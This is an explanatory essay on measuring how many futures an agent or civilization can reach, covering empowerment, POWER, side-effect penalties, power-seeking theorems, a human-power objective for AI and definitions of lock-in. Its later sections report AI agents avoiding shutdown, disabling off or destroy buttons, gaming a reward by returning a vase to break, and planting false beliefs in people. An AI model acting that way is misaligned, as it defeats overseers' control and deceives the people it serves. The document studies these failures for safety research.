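Q's higher score does not mean it is more likely to end well. If its one unacceptable end state has a 97% chance, Q has only a 3% chance of reaching an acceptable one, compared with 25% for P. If the unacceptable end state has a 1% chance, Q's chance is 99%. Q scores 0.6 in both cases. Ignoring these probabilities matters less for a company, which can choose its second site after building on the first. A civilization may be unable to choose which end state it reaches, in which case the score includes futures that nobody can choose.

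The score also depends on how demanding the standard is. If people could also tolerate all six variants of the world regime, there would be eleven acceptable end states. P would then score 8/11 (about 0.73) and Q 3/11 (about 0.27). The six variants are near-duplicates, so the score has the same fault as simple counting. Vincke argues similarly in *About Robustness Analysis* that robustness in general depends on the margin a decision-maker will allow. Someone who accepts any solution within 5% of the best will call more solutions robust than someone who insists on 1%.

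### The price of staying open

Waiting means giving up benefits in the meantime, and these can be worth more than what one learns. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when putting it off costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the original constitution example with full control, waiting avoids an even chance of losing 40, which is worth 20, but gives up the immediate benefit of 10. If the immediate benefit were above 20, the civilization should adopt the constitution at once.

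Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should postpone spending on climate change until the science improves. Postponing keeps open the option of spending the money on something else, but the planet may warm in the meantime, and some of the damage may be permanent.

Delay also exposes a civilization to whatever else might destroy it. Suppose that settling some question now would eliminate the one-in-six risk of catastrophe that Ord estimates for the coming century. To justify waiting, a century of further reflection would have to make the eventual outcome at least a fifth better, because the civilization would have only a five-in-six chance of surviving to benefit.

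*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the prospect of learning favours flexibility more widely than economists had recognised. But even when a decision is irreversible, that prospect may not favour flexibility if decision-makers are very reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another.

Keeping options open can also use up the resources that would make any of them worthwhile. A country that builds railways in three gauges to avoid committing to a standard cannot run a train across its whole network.

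A civilization that judges each delay separately may never commit at all. Suppose each extra century of reflection would make the final decision 1% better, but the delay would lose only 0.5% of its value. Waiting one more century would then always look better than deciding now, so the civilization would wait forever and get none of the benefit, which is worse than deciding at almost any date.

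## Measuring how many futures one agent can reach

AI researchers measure choice by using a model of how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions to work out what the agent could bring about, so they don't need a list of options in advance. Their measures describe a single agent, such as a robot, but measures for many people at once build on them.

### States, actions and transitions

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, which are complete descriptions of the situation at one moment; the actions available in each state; and transition probabilities, which give the likelihood of each next state after each action.

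Suppose a robot stands on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, and its state is the cell it occupies. At each step it can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. Every move succeeds, except that a move into the outer wall leaves the robot where it is. In two steps, a robot that starts in the centre can reach any of 13 cells: the centre, its four neighbours and the eight cells two moves away. A robot that starts in a corner can reach only 6.

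### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it, the empowerment of a state is

Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

where A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is what the agent's sensors detect afterwards. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that someone would learn about S′, on average, by being told A. The maximum covers every possible probability distribution over action sequences, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do and not on what it is likely to do. Engineers use the same quantity, called channel capacity, to describe how much information a noisy telephone line can carry.

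If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states the agent can reach and tell apart. On the grid, two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits in the centre and log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits in a corner. Klyubin and colleagues first illustrated the measure with the same five moves in a 10 by 10 maze. Five-step empowerment there ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, corresponding to 11 to 46 reachable cells.

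Noise lowers empowerment even if it leaves every state reachable. A switch that reliably sends the robot to one of two rooms gives it 1 bit of empowerment. This falls to 0.53 bits if the switch sends the robot to the wrong room 10% of the time, and to zero if it does so half the time. For policies P and Q, empowerment gives the same result as counting, 3 bits for P and 2 for Q, if the civilization can pick any end state that its policy leads to, but it is zero under both if the percentages describe pure chance.

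Empowerment also depends on whether an agent can detect its effects. Salge and colleagues describe a robot that can push a box but cannot sense it. The box adds nothing to the robot's empowerment until the robot gains a sensor for it. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has.

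### POWER

Empowerment doesn't account for an agent's goals. Suppose a prisoner can have either a lamp with 1,024 colours or the key to the cell. The lamp gives 10 bits of empowerment, while the key gives 1 bit, because it only lets the prisoner choose between being inside and outside. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that reliably attaining many different goals requires empowerment, but that an agent can have unlimited empowerment over things irrelevant to all its goals. In the paper's simulations, the measures compared were correlated but identified the same best state only about half the time.

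Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure that does include goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives each state a number, and average over many such functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that an agent starting in state s could collect under R. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control its starting state, and the factor in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

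Suppose each cell on the grid has a reward that is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of k such numbers is k/(k + 1) on average. For an extremely impatient robot, with γ close to 0, only the reward in its next cell matters. It has five choices in the centre, where its POWER is 5/6 (0.83), and three in a corner, where its POWER is 3/4 (0.75). An extremely patient robot, with γ close to 1, is affected only by the reward where it finally settles. It can reach all 25 cells from anywhere, so its POWER is 25/26 (0.96) in every cell.

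These numbers depend on which goals go into the average. If the average includes only the goal of being switched off, the switched-off state has the highest possible POWER.

POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best actions. Turner and colleagues note that by this standard, anyone can choose a winning lottery ticket. They imagine an agent with five possible end states. Two of these can each be reached only by one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, and an agent exploring at random would almost certainly never find either one. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses only the strategies the agent knows, which comes close to counting usable options. For a patient agent with uniform random rewards, ignoring the two hidden end states lowers POWER from 5/6 to 3/4.

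### Penalties for closing off states

The other two measures rate an action by how much it changes what the agent can do. They are meant to prevent cases like a robot breaking a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter.

Relative reachability comes from researchers at the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It compares the agent's actual state s with a baseline state b:

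Penalty = (1/N) × sum over all states x of max(r(b, x) − r(s, x), 0)

In the simplest version, r(s, x) is the agent's best chance of ever reaching state x from state s. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all N states, and gains do not offset losses. Earlier methods measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so breaking one vase incurred the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred.

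The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent irreversible changes that it did not cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt, which stopped a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break.

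Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for one step, then projecting both cases forward to catch delayed effects. But doing nothing can be harmful. If an agent is driving on a winding road with coffee in the car, doing nothing would cause a crash and spill the coffee, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling it while driving safely.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. Their penalty uses a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include the right one:

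Penalty = sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward for an action is its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how cautious the agent is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other kinds of score and adjusts λ during operation to limit how often bad outcomes occur.

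Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, while relative reachability penalizes only losses. An agent that disables its own off switch gains ability compared with being shut down, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch working. Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests in small grid worlds, while relative reachability failed two, including the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues later found that an agent using relative reachability also left the switch alone if the penalty included gains, but they warned that penalizing gains can discourage beneficial changes. In one of the tests, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. This is encouraging when we don't know which goals will matter, although the test worlds had only a handful of objects.

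Both penalties concern what the acting agent can still do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that neither penalty measures what the people around the agent can do.

### A one-way door

Suppose a wall now divides the grid into a western room of three columns and an eastern room of two. The only opening is a door just east of the centre, which the robot can pass through only from west to east. The robot can still reach all 25 cells from the western room, but only 10 once it goes through the door.

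Adding the wall and door does not change two-step empowerment at the centre, because the robot can still reach the same 13 cells. The measures differ once the robot has to decide whether to go through the door. The POWER and penalty rows below assume a patient robot.

| Measure | Robot stays in the centre | Robot goes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, two steps | 3.70 bits (13 cells) | 3.00 bits (8 cells) |
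| Empowerment, four steps | 4.64 bits (25 cells) | 3.32 bits (10 cells) |
| POWER, random rewards | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0.60 |
| Attainable utility penalty, one goal per cell | 0 | 0.60 |
| Attainable utility penalty, many random goals | 0 | 0.05 |

The two attainable utility rows differ only in their auxiliary goals. With one goal per cell, the robot can no longer achieve 15 of its 25 goals. With random goals, the best of 10 cells is usually almost as good as the best of 25, so the robot loses little. Using one goal per cell suits a designer who expects one particular cell to turn out to be irreplaceable, while random goals suit one who thinks any good cell will do.

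A different baseline can change which action is penalized. Suppose the floor in the centre will carry the robot through the door unless it steps west. Stepping west keeps 25 cells reachable, while doing nothing leaves 10. Relative reachability gives no penalty for stepping west. With one goal per cell, attainable utility preservation gives a penalty of 15/10, or 1.5, which is larger than the penalty for going through the door in the original case. Designers may want this penalty for a robot that is about to be switched off, but it would be a poor rule for a civilization that will be trapped unless it acts.

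Empowerment has no baseline, so it is the same whether an agent keeps a set of futures or exchanges it for another of the same size. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The vase breaks, but the agent's empowerment may stay the same because the sushi survives.

All of these measures depend on the time horizon. One-step empowerment is the same in the middle of a tiny locked room as in an open field. But on the original grid without the wall, an agent can get from any cell to any other within eight steps, so eight-step empowerment is 4.64 bits everywhere and can't be used to rank the centre above a corner. Discounting replaces this sharp cut-off with a gradual one. If reachability falls by 1% for each step of distance, relative reachability penalizes even a single step west from the centre by about 0.006, because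 15 cells are now one step further away.

Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment depends only on where the agent ends up after a fixed number of steps. Two agents can have the same possible end states even if only one can choose what happens along the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this by defining empowerment over the whole path.

### Causal entropic forces

In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a physical counterpart to these measures, a "causal entropic force" that pushes a system towards states with more possible future paths. They suggested that this force could produce seemingly intelligent behaviour. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains that the principle treats all available paths as equally likely. On the original grid, 25 two-step paths start in the centre and 11 start in a corner, so the force would push the robot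 away from the corner.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, argued that if time is discrete and random noise is the same in every state, the entropy of future paths is also the same everywhere, and the force is zero. The grid gives some intuition for this, because only the walls make the number of paths differ between cells. He added that in continuous time the entropy depends on a function that the original paper did not specify. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximizes the diversity of future paths "only partially true". The idea also lacks a secure basis in physics because, according to Salge and colleagues, it would follow from a principle about entropy production that nobody has derived.

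### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues used their definition of POWER to examine an older claim that very capable agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals. They proved that, in certain environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

Here "most" refers to the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states. Suppose an agent can go left to one final state or right to a junction that leads to either of two others. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. The highest reward is on the right in four of them and on the left in two, so going right is optimal for most assignments. The theorems extend this argument to any reward function. If what the agent can do after one action includes a copy of what it can do after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many reassignments of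 the rewards as the second.

One version of the result holds for every discount rate but requires symmetries that few environments have. Another applies more widely but assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. For most reward functions, such an agent would do best to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state it cannot leave, while staying on usually gives it access to many places where it could settle.

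The proofs assume a finite number of states and an optimal agent that can observe its whole environment. Turner and colleagues say that trained systems are rarely optimal, that many real tasks are only partly observable, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality to cover agents whose choices can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) derives a prediction that applies to trained systems only to the extent that they optimize the reward function they were trained on.

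The action with the most POWER is not always best. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to three final states, but another reaches two of them sooner. The first route has more POWER (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the second is optimal for two-thirds of the goals.

A majority of reassignments also cannot be read as a probability, because designers choose reward functions deliberately and may pick goals unlike a typical reassignment. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may be hard to specify goals that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

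Near-duplicates distort the count of reassignments, as they do menu counting. If a civilization could choose freely among the end states under P and Q, the best end state would be under P in 8 of every 12 assignments of rewards. But if nobody cares who holds office, P's six variants of the world regime count as one end state, and the proportion falls to 3 in 7.

Turner and colleagues cite sceptics, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, for the view that fears of power-seeking AI come from treating machines as if they were human. The theorems concern only which actions best serve a given goal, so they do not show that any machine has a drive for power. They also cover only one decision-maker. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand when an agent that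 keeps its own options open would take options away from others.

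## Extending the measures from one agent to a civilization

All the measures for a single agent start from the actions open to that agent. A civilization's members act separately, and what each can reach depends on what the others do, so the civilization has no single set of actions to start from.

### One agent or many

One approach treats the whole population as a single agent whose action combines everyone's actions. Suppose ten people each hold a lever, and a dam's gate opens only if all ten pull. Together they can have the gate open or closed, which is 1 bit of choice. But this figure assumes perfect coordination. It stays at 1 bit even if the ten cannot talk to one another or disagree about whether to open the gate, so it may count options they cannot use.

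The other approach scores each person separately and adds up the scores. If nobody else is going to pull, no single person can change anything, so each has 0 bits and the total is 0, which leaves out the one thing the group can do. Adding can also overstate the group's choice. Suppose two people at opposite ends of a staircase each have a switch for the same lamp. Each can decide whether the lamp is lit if the other leaves the second switch alone, so each has 1 bit and the total is 2. But the lamp has only two states, so the pair has at most 1 bit of choice about it.

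Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated small grid worlds containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move the boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds. A more capable assistant did not always do more damage.

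The simulated bystanders never adapted to being blocked, and the worlds were designed to produce such conflicts, so these percentages are not estimates for real workplaces. But the effect requires only a shared bottleneck, such as a few meeting rooms that an AI scheduler keeps booking for one manager. Yang and colleagues add that a person can lose influence over a state that is still reachable. For example, a bystander might still be able to reach every corner of the grid, but only when somebody else happens to move the boxes.

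### How many goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham combine scores for the members of a population into a score for the whole population. They designed it as an objective for an AI system, but it can also serve as a measure of how much choice people have. The system needs a world model, which describes how one state leads to another, and a model of how each person would behave if they had a particular goal, but it doesn't need information about what anyone wants.

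A goal is a set of states in which the person has what they want. The person's goal-attainment capability, C, is 1 if the goal is met in the present state s. Otherwise,

C(s) = γₕ × average of C(s′)

where s′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If the world ends in a state that does not meet the goal, C is 0. C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. The average allows for what the person would do to pursue the goal and for what everybody else would do, given all the goals they might have.

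The axioms behind this formula require C to depend only on the probabilities of different outcomes, to be zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and to be determined by its values one step later. These and three more technical axioms imply that C is a transformation of an average, but not which one. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest transformation that fits and describe the choice as pragmatic.

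The next step combines all of a person's possible goals into individual power, I, measured in bits:

I = log₂(sum over goals of C^ζ)

The sum is the effective number of goals the person can attain. Its form follows from requiring that every goal count in the same way, independently of the others, and that unattainable goals count for nothing. Under another axiom, delaying all goals equally must not change which of two situations gives more power, so each term must be a power of C. A preference for reliable outcomes makes the exponent ζ greater than 1. The numbers of attainable goals in two unrelated matters multiply, so the measure takes a logarithm to make the person's power over them add up.

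Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural value for ζ. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 2 × 1² = 2 effective goals, or 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has 4 × (½)² = 1 effective goal, or 0 bits. If ζ were 1, both would have 1 bit.

Unlike empowerment, this measure allows for mistakes. Suppose a person facing k options picks the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means they choose more reliably. Power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 100 options, power falls to 1.5 bits, while empowerment rises to 6.6 bits.

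Awkwardly, the preference for reliability can put policy Q far ahead of policy P even when the ruler decides nothing under either. Suppose each end state is one possible goal, and ignore delay. A ruler who could choose freely among the end states would have 3 bits under P and 2 under Q, as with empowerment. If chance alone picks the end state, P scores log₂(8 × 0.125²) = −3 bits and Q scores log₂(0.97² + 3 × 0.01²) = −0.09 bits, because one goal is almost certain to be met under Q. Heitzig and Potham's full definition also requires the present state to meet some goal, which would keep both scores above zero but leave Q ahead.

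### Combining people, times and risks

Aggregate power, A, combines the individual scores at one moment:

A = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

Each person's term is large if they have little power and shrinks towards zero as their power grows. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the score favours people with little power.

The sum follows from treating everyone alike, comparing situations without regard to people they do not affect, and requiring that adding an all-powerful person leave the score unchanged. Two further axioms determine the shape of each term. The first is that delaying everyone's goals equally, which takes the same number of bits from each person, must not change which situation ranks higher. The second is the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the score. This rules out a plain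 total of everyone's bits, as does requiring that some losses be beyond compensation. The outer logarithm again makes a single person's power over unrelated matters add up.

Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1, gains to k people who start with 1 bit each can never make up for taking another person from 1 bit to 0. If ξ is 2, k can be at most 3. Suppose four people have 1 bit each, which is one yes-or-no choice. Their terms add up to 4 × 2⁻² = 1, so A is 0. If one of them loses that choice, that person's term rises to 2⁰ = 1. The other three terms stay above zero however much power those people gain, so the sum exceeds 1 and A is negative. Even if the three rise to 10 bits each, or 1,024 attainable goals, A stays just below 0.

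This protection weakens as the population grows. With a fifth person, the terms initially add up to 1.25. If one person drops to 0 bits and the other four rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 4 × 2⁻⁶ = 1.06, so A rises. To make the loss impossible to offset among 8 billion people, ξ would have to be about 33. Each extra bit would then make a person's term 8.6 billion times smaller, and the score would depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power. A civilization could lose most of its possible futures without changing the score, as long as its weakest members were no worse off. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

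The aggregate also uses only individual scores, so it doesn't separately measure what people can do as a group. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest scoring the collective power of every group as well. Ten people can form 1,023 groups, counting each individual as a group, and each extra person roughly doubles the number.

Long-term power, L, extends the score over time and uncertainty:

L = −log₂ E[(sum over t of γᵣ^t × 2^(−ηAₜ))^ρ]

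Aₜ is aggregate power t steps from now, and E is the average over the possible courses of events. The axioms determine less here. One of them, impatience, requires the discount rate γᵣ to be below 1. Others narrow the choice to a family of formulas with logarithms and exponentials, but that family also includes a plain average and formulas that favour extremes. Heitzig and Potham choose positive values of η and ρ because they want the robot to avoid large swings in power and to reduce uncertainty. With both set to 1 and only a single moment to consider, a guaranteed 2 bits of aggregate power scores 2, while an even chance of 0 or 4 bits scores 0.9.

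Discounting the future is more appropriate for an assistant than for a measure of long-run choice. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, a loss of power in a thousand years counts about 0.004% as much as the same loss today.

### What a robot with this objective would do

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the objective in a small grid world with one robot and one person. A locked door separated the person from a target cell. The robot did not know which cell was the target, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. It first learned how the person would behave with each goal, then learned by trial and error which of its own actions raised the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

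This result shows that a robot can be useful without guessing what someone wants, at least in a tiny world with one obstacle. Because only one person was present, it doesn't show how the objective trades one person's power against another's. The other predictions come from small models worked out on paper. In some of them the robot behaves well, for example by asking for confirmation before acting on an order and by committing in advance to what each of its buttons will do.

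In others it resists being destroyed. Suppose a person can attain about 100 goals with the robot's help, and the robot expects a 1% chance at each step that the person will press its pause button and a 1% chance that they will press its destroy button. The robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. If the person could attain only about one goal without help, it disables both. If the chance of the person pressing the destroy button is 0.1% and they could attain at least 92 goals alone, the robot leaves both working. The destroy button therefore works only when the person is very unlikely to use it, which makes it a poor example of a usable option.

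The 2025 paper gives several other cases:

- Deception. Two people will each cooperate if they expect the other not to. With accurate beliefs, one attains their goal for certain and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot makes each believe falsely that the other will refuse to cooperate, both cooperate and each has a three-in-four chance. The robot prefers the false beliefs.
- Paternalism. A robot that could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma withholds it unless the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step.
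- Accidental power-seeking. A robot opens boxes of switches, most of which have labels that only robots can read. It hands over the switches that people can use and moves on to the next box, so it ends up controlling more than they do.
- Concentration. If power rises steeply enough with resources, the robot may give everything to one person, despite its aversion to inequality.

Heitzig and Potham reply that these behaviours occur only when they increase aggregate human power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. But this reply depends on the score capturing everything that matters about power. Heitzig and Potham expect the score to miss something, so they want the robot to maximize it only loosely. They also suggest making the robot assume that it might one day fail or become corrupted, which would give it a reason not to let people depend on it too much.

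### Staying in a desirable region

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, offers an alternative that does not count goals. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to find out when a system can stay within set limits. Its main concept is the viability kernel, the set of starting states from which some course of action keeps the system within the limits forever.

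Suppose a pollutant builds up in the atmosphere and nothing removes it. The limit is a stock of 100 units, and a civilization can cut its yearly emissions by at most one unit each year. If it emits 10 units this year and makes the largest possible cut every year after that, it adds 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 units. The kernel therefore includes a current stock of 45 but not 46. Starting from 46, even the largest possible cuts keep the civilization within the limit for only nine years, and it breaks the limit in the tenth. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), which applies the theory to a lake and a neighbouring farm, cites Aubin's proof of the general result that no course of action can prevent a system outside the kernel from eventually leaving the limits.

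In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (2016), Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues extended the idea by asking what happens if people stop managing the system, and whether they can return to a desirable state after leaving it. They compared humanity to a boat on a river with sunny and dark stretches, where rowing stands for management.

| Region | What is possible from there |
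|---|---|
| Shelter | Staying in desirable states forever without management |
| Glade | Reaching a shelter without leaving desirable states |
| Lake | Staying in desirable states by constant management, or reaching a shelter by passing through undesirable ones |
| Backwater | Staying in desirable states by management, but never reaching a shelter |
| Eddy | Returning to desirable states again and again, but never staying |
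| Abyss | Visiting desirable states for a while at most, before losing them for good |
| Trench | Never reaching a desirable state again |

The scheme has other names for states from which people can reach a shelter or a backwater only by passing through undesirable states. If emissions stay constant without management, a civilization with zero emissions and a stock of up to 100 is in a shelter. With emissions of 10, a stock of 45 is a glade and a stock of 46 is already an abyss, although conditions will remain desirable for years.

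The backwater is particularly relevant to keeping options open. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world" in which people control nature in minute detail. Life there could be good indefinitely, but people could never stop managing nature because they would have changed the ecosystem irreversibly. A count of desirable futures might not distinguish this world from one that people could safely leave alone.

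The regions also create dilemmas. In a lake, people must choose between uninterrupted good conditions and eventual safety. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a rapid move to a carbon-free economy might pose this choice if it temporarily made poorer countries worse off. In some lakes, one of the two choices disappears after a deadline. In a glade, the present state may offer more flexibility than the shelter does, so moving to the shelter for safety can mean giving up options.

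This classification requires no probabilities or list of goals, and it distinguishes keeping a good state from regaining one. It does not measure how many options remain, because a shelter with one possible way of life gets the same label as a shelter with a thousand. It also treats humanity as a single agent, which unrealistically assumes perfect coordination.

### Obstacles to real use

Both methods need a model of how the world works. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that computes the regions automatically, and applies it to a model with three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, world economic output and knowledge about renewable energy. The algorithm divides the possible states into a grid. With 100 steps per variable, three variables give a million cells and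 ten give 10²⁰, and a realistic model of a civilization would have far more than ten variables.

Heitzig and Potham leave building a world model to others and plan to develop ways to estimate their score in models too large to calculate it exactly. They warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, in which people seem more powerful than they are. The set of possible goals can also distort the score, since some goals come in many more variations than others. They consider making every state a goal, but the score would then depend on how finely the model divides the world into states.

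The model of human behaviour may be harder to get right. In the dam example, anyone who wants the gate closed can refuse to pull, while anyone who wants it open needs the other nine to help. If each of the nine would help with a probability of 50%, a person's individual power is almost exactly 0 bits. It is 0.2 bits if the probability is 90%, and 0.88 bits if it is 99%. The levers are the same in all three cases, and only the predicted cooperation differs. The best menu size also depends on the model of behaviour. With ζ = 2, it is about two options if β is 1 and 147 if β is 5, so a robot that underestimated people's judgement would remove options they could have used well.

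People's goals can also be incompatible. In the pollution example, suppose one group insists that the stock never exceed 100 and another that emissions never fall below 3 units a year, because its income depends on them. From a stock of 45 and emissions of 10, a civilization could satisfy either group forever, but no starting point would let it satisfy both, because adding 3 units a year would eventually push the stock past 100. Heitzig and colleagues suggest human rights or the United Nations' development goals as standards for a desirable state, but their method requires someone to choose the standard first. Heitzig and Potham avoid a shared standard by scoring each person separately, so high individual scores do not show that everyone could get what they want at the same time.

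Someone must also decide who counts as a person. Heitzig and Potham expect this and related problems in population ethics to arise when the score covers very large populations. If a population doubles and each person's power stays the same, aggregate power, A, falls by 1 bit because the sum has twice as many terms. Every birth lowers the score unless the child is all-powerful or adds enough to other people's power. If the dead drop out of the sum, the death of someone with little power raises the score. Keeping the dead in the sum with zero power would remove that incentive, but the score would then fall with each generation, even if the living had more choice than ever.

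## Lock-in as a loss of uncertainty about the future

Scoring what each person could attain requires a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave. Another approach measures only how predictable a civilization's long-run future has become. If a well-informed observer would once have considered a hundred outcomes plausible but would now consider only two plausible, the civilization has lost most of its alternatives, whatever the cause.

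### The definition

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out this approach in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability.

They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, because institutions run by such AI might pursue fixed goals for millions of years. But their definition of lock-in does not mention AI or rulers. Their examples of lock-in events include human extinction and many independent groups setting off to settle space in different directions, after which nobody could coordinate them again. Such a dispersal would lock in the absence of a world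 government, which someone who values plural futures might welcome.

Lock-in is a sudden or gradual fall in uncertainty about the future, so it can happen only if the future is uncertain beforehand. If competition would always have driven every civilization to the same end, there would never have been much choice, but no event would count as lock-in. The amount of uncertainty at a given time is therefore a better guide to how much choice remains than whether lock-in has occurred.

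In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote of key aspects of a civilization becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues rejected this as a definition of lock-in because whether a change is possible depends on who could make it and what options they have. For example, if somebody creates beings that dislike a certain reform and gives them the vote, it is unclear whether the reform is possible for them, but it is clearly improbable.

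### Whose uncertainty counts

People can become more certain about the future without anything in the world changing. If an astronomer discovers that an unstoppable asteroid will hit Earth in fifty years, the discovery does not lock in the catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues therefore treat lock-in as a change in the odds that an imagined, hyper-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilizations similar to ours. This observer knows far more than we do but still treats some processes as random, such as the weather and the exact DNA of future people.

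Ordinary people can then be unsure what odds the observer would give. Someone who says that a world government has a 50% chance of being very stable means there is a 50% chance that the observer would give it a very high chance of lasting.

The observer's knowledge must be limited, because if the world is deterministic, an observer who knew everything would foresee all of history and never see any uncertainty disappear. The date of a lock-in therefore depends on what counts as random. Suppose a council chooses a permanent constitution by one vote, and the deciding member's choice depends on their mood that morning. If moods are random, the vote locks in the constitution, but if the observer could have predicted the mood a week earlier, the lock-in had happened by then.

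Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned with global value lock-in. Powerful actors who might have come to hold many different values all end up with values from a much smaller set, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Everyone else could disagree with them without affecting the result. The lock-in need not be permanent, as long as it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is. It can also be gradual, because a group could first make society stable in general and then take centuries to decide which values to entrench.

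### Stability and path-dependence

Formation Research, an organisation that studies the risks of lock-in, uses a simpler definition: a feature is locked in if it stays stable for a long time. Researchers decide in each case how much the feature may vary and still count as stable. The Great Wall of China is a lock-in by this definition, even though some of its bricks have moved. Stability is easier to measure than an imaginary observer's odds, but researchers have to wait a long time to confirm it. Past stability also does not guarantee that a feature will last, since a government could decide to demolish the wall next year.

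The term also has unrelated uses. Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI lock-in" in *Position* to mean people relying on AI so heavily that they lose skills and can no longer function well without it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers defining lock-in as a state of society that will probably persist, but finds problems with both loose and strict descriptions of that state. Under a loose description, a pleasant society that lasts for thousands of years counts as locked in, which seems wrong. Under a strict one, a society trapped in an endless cycle of booms and busts does not count, because it keeps changing.

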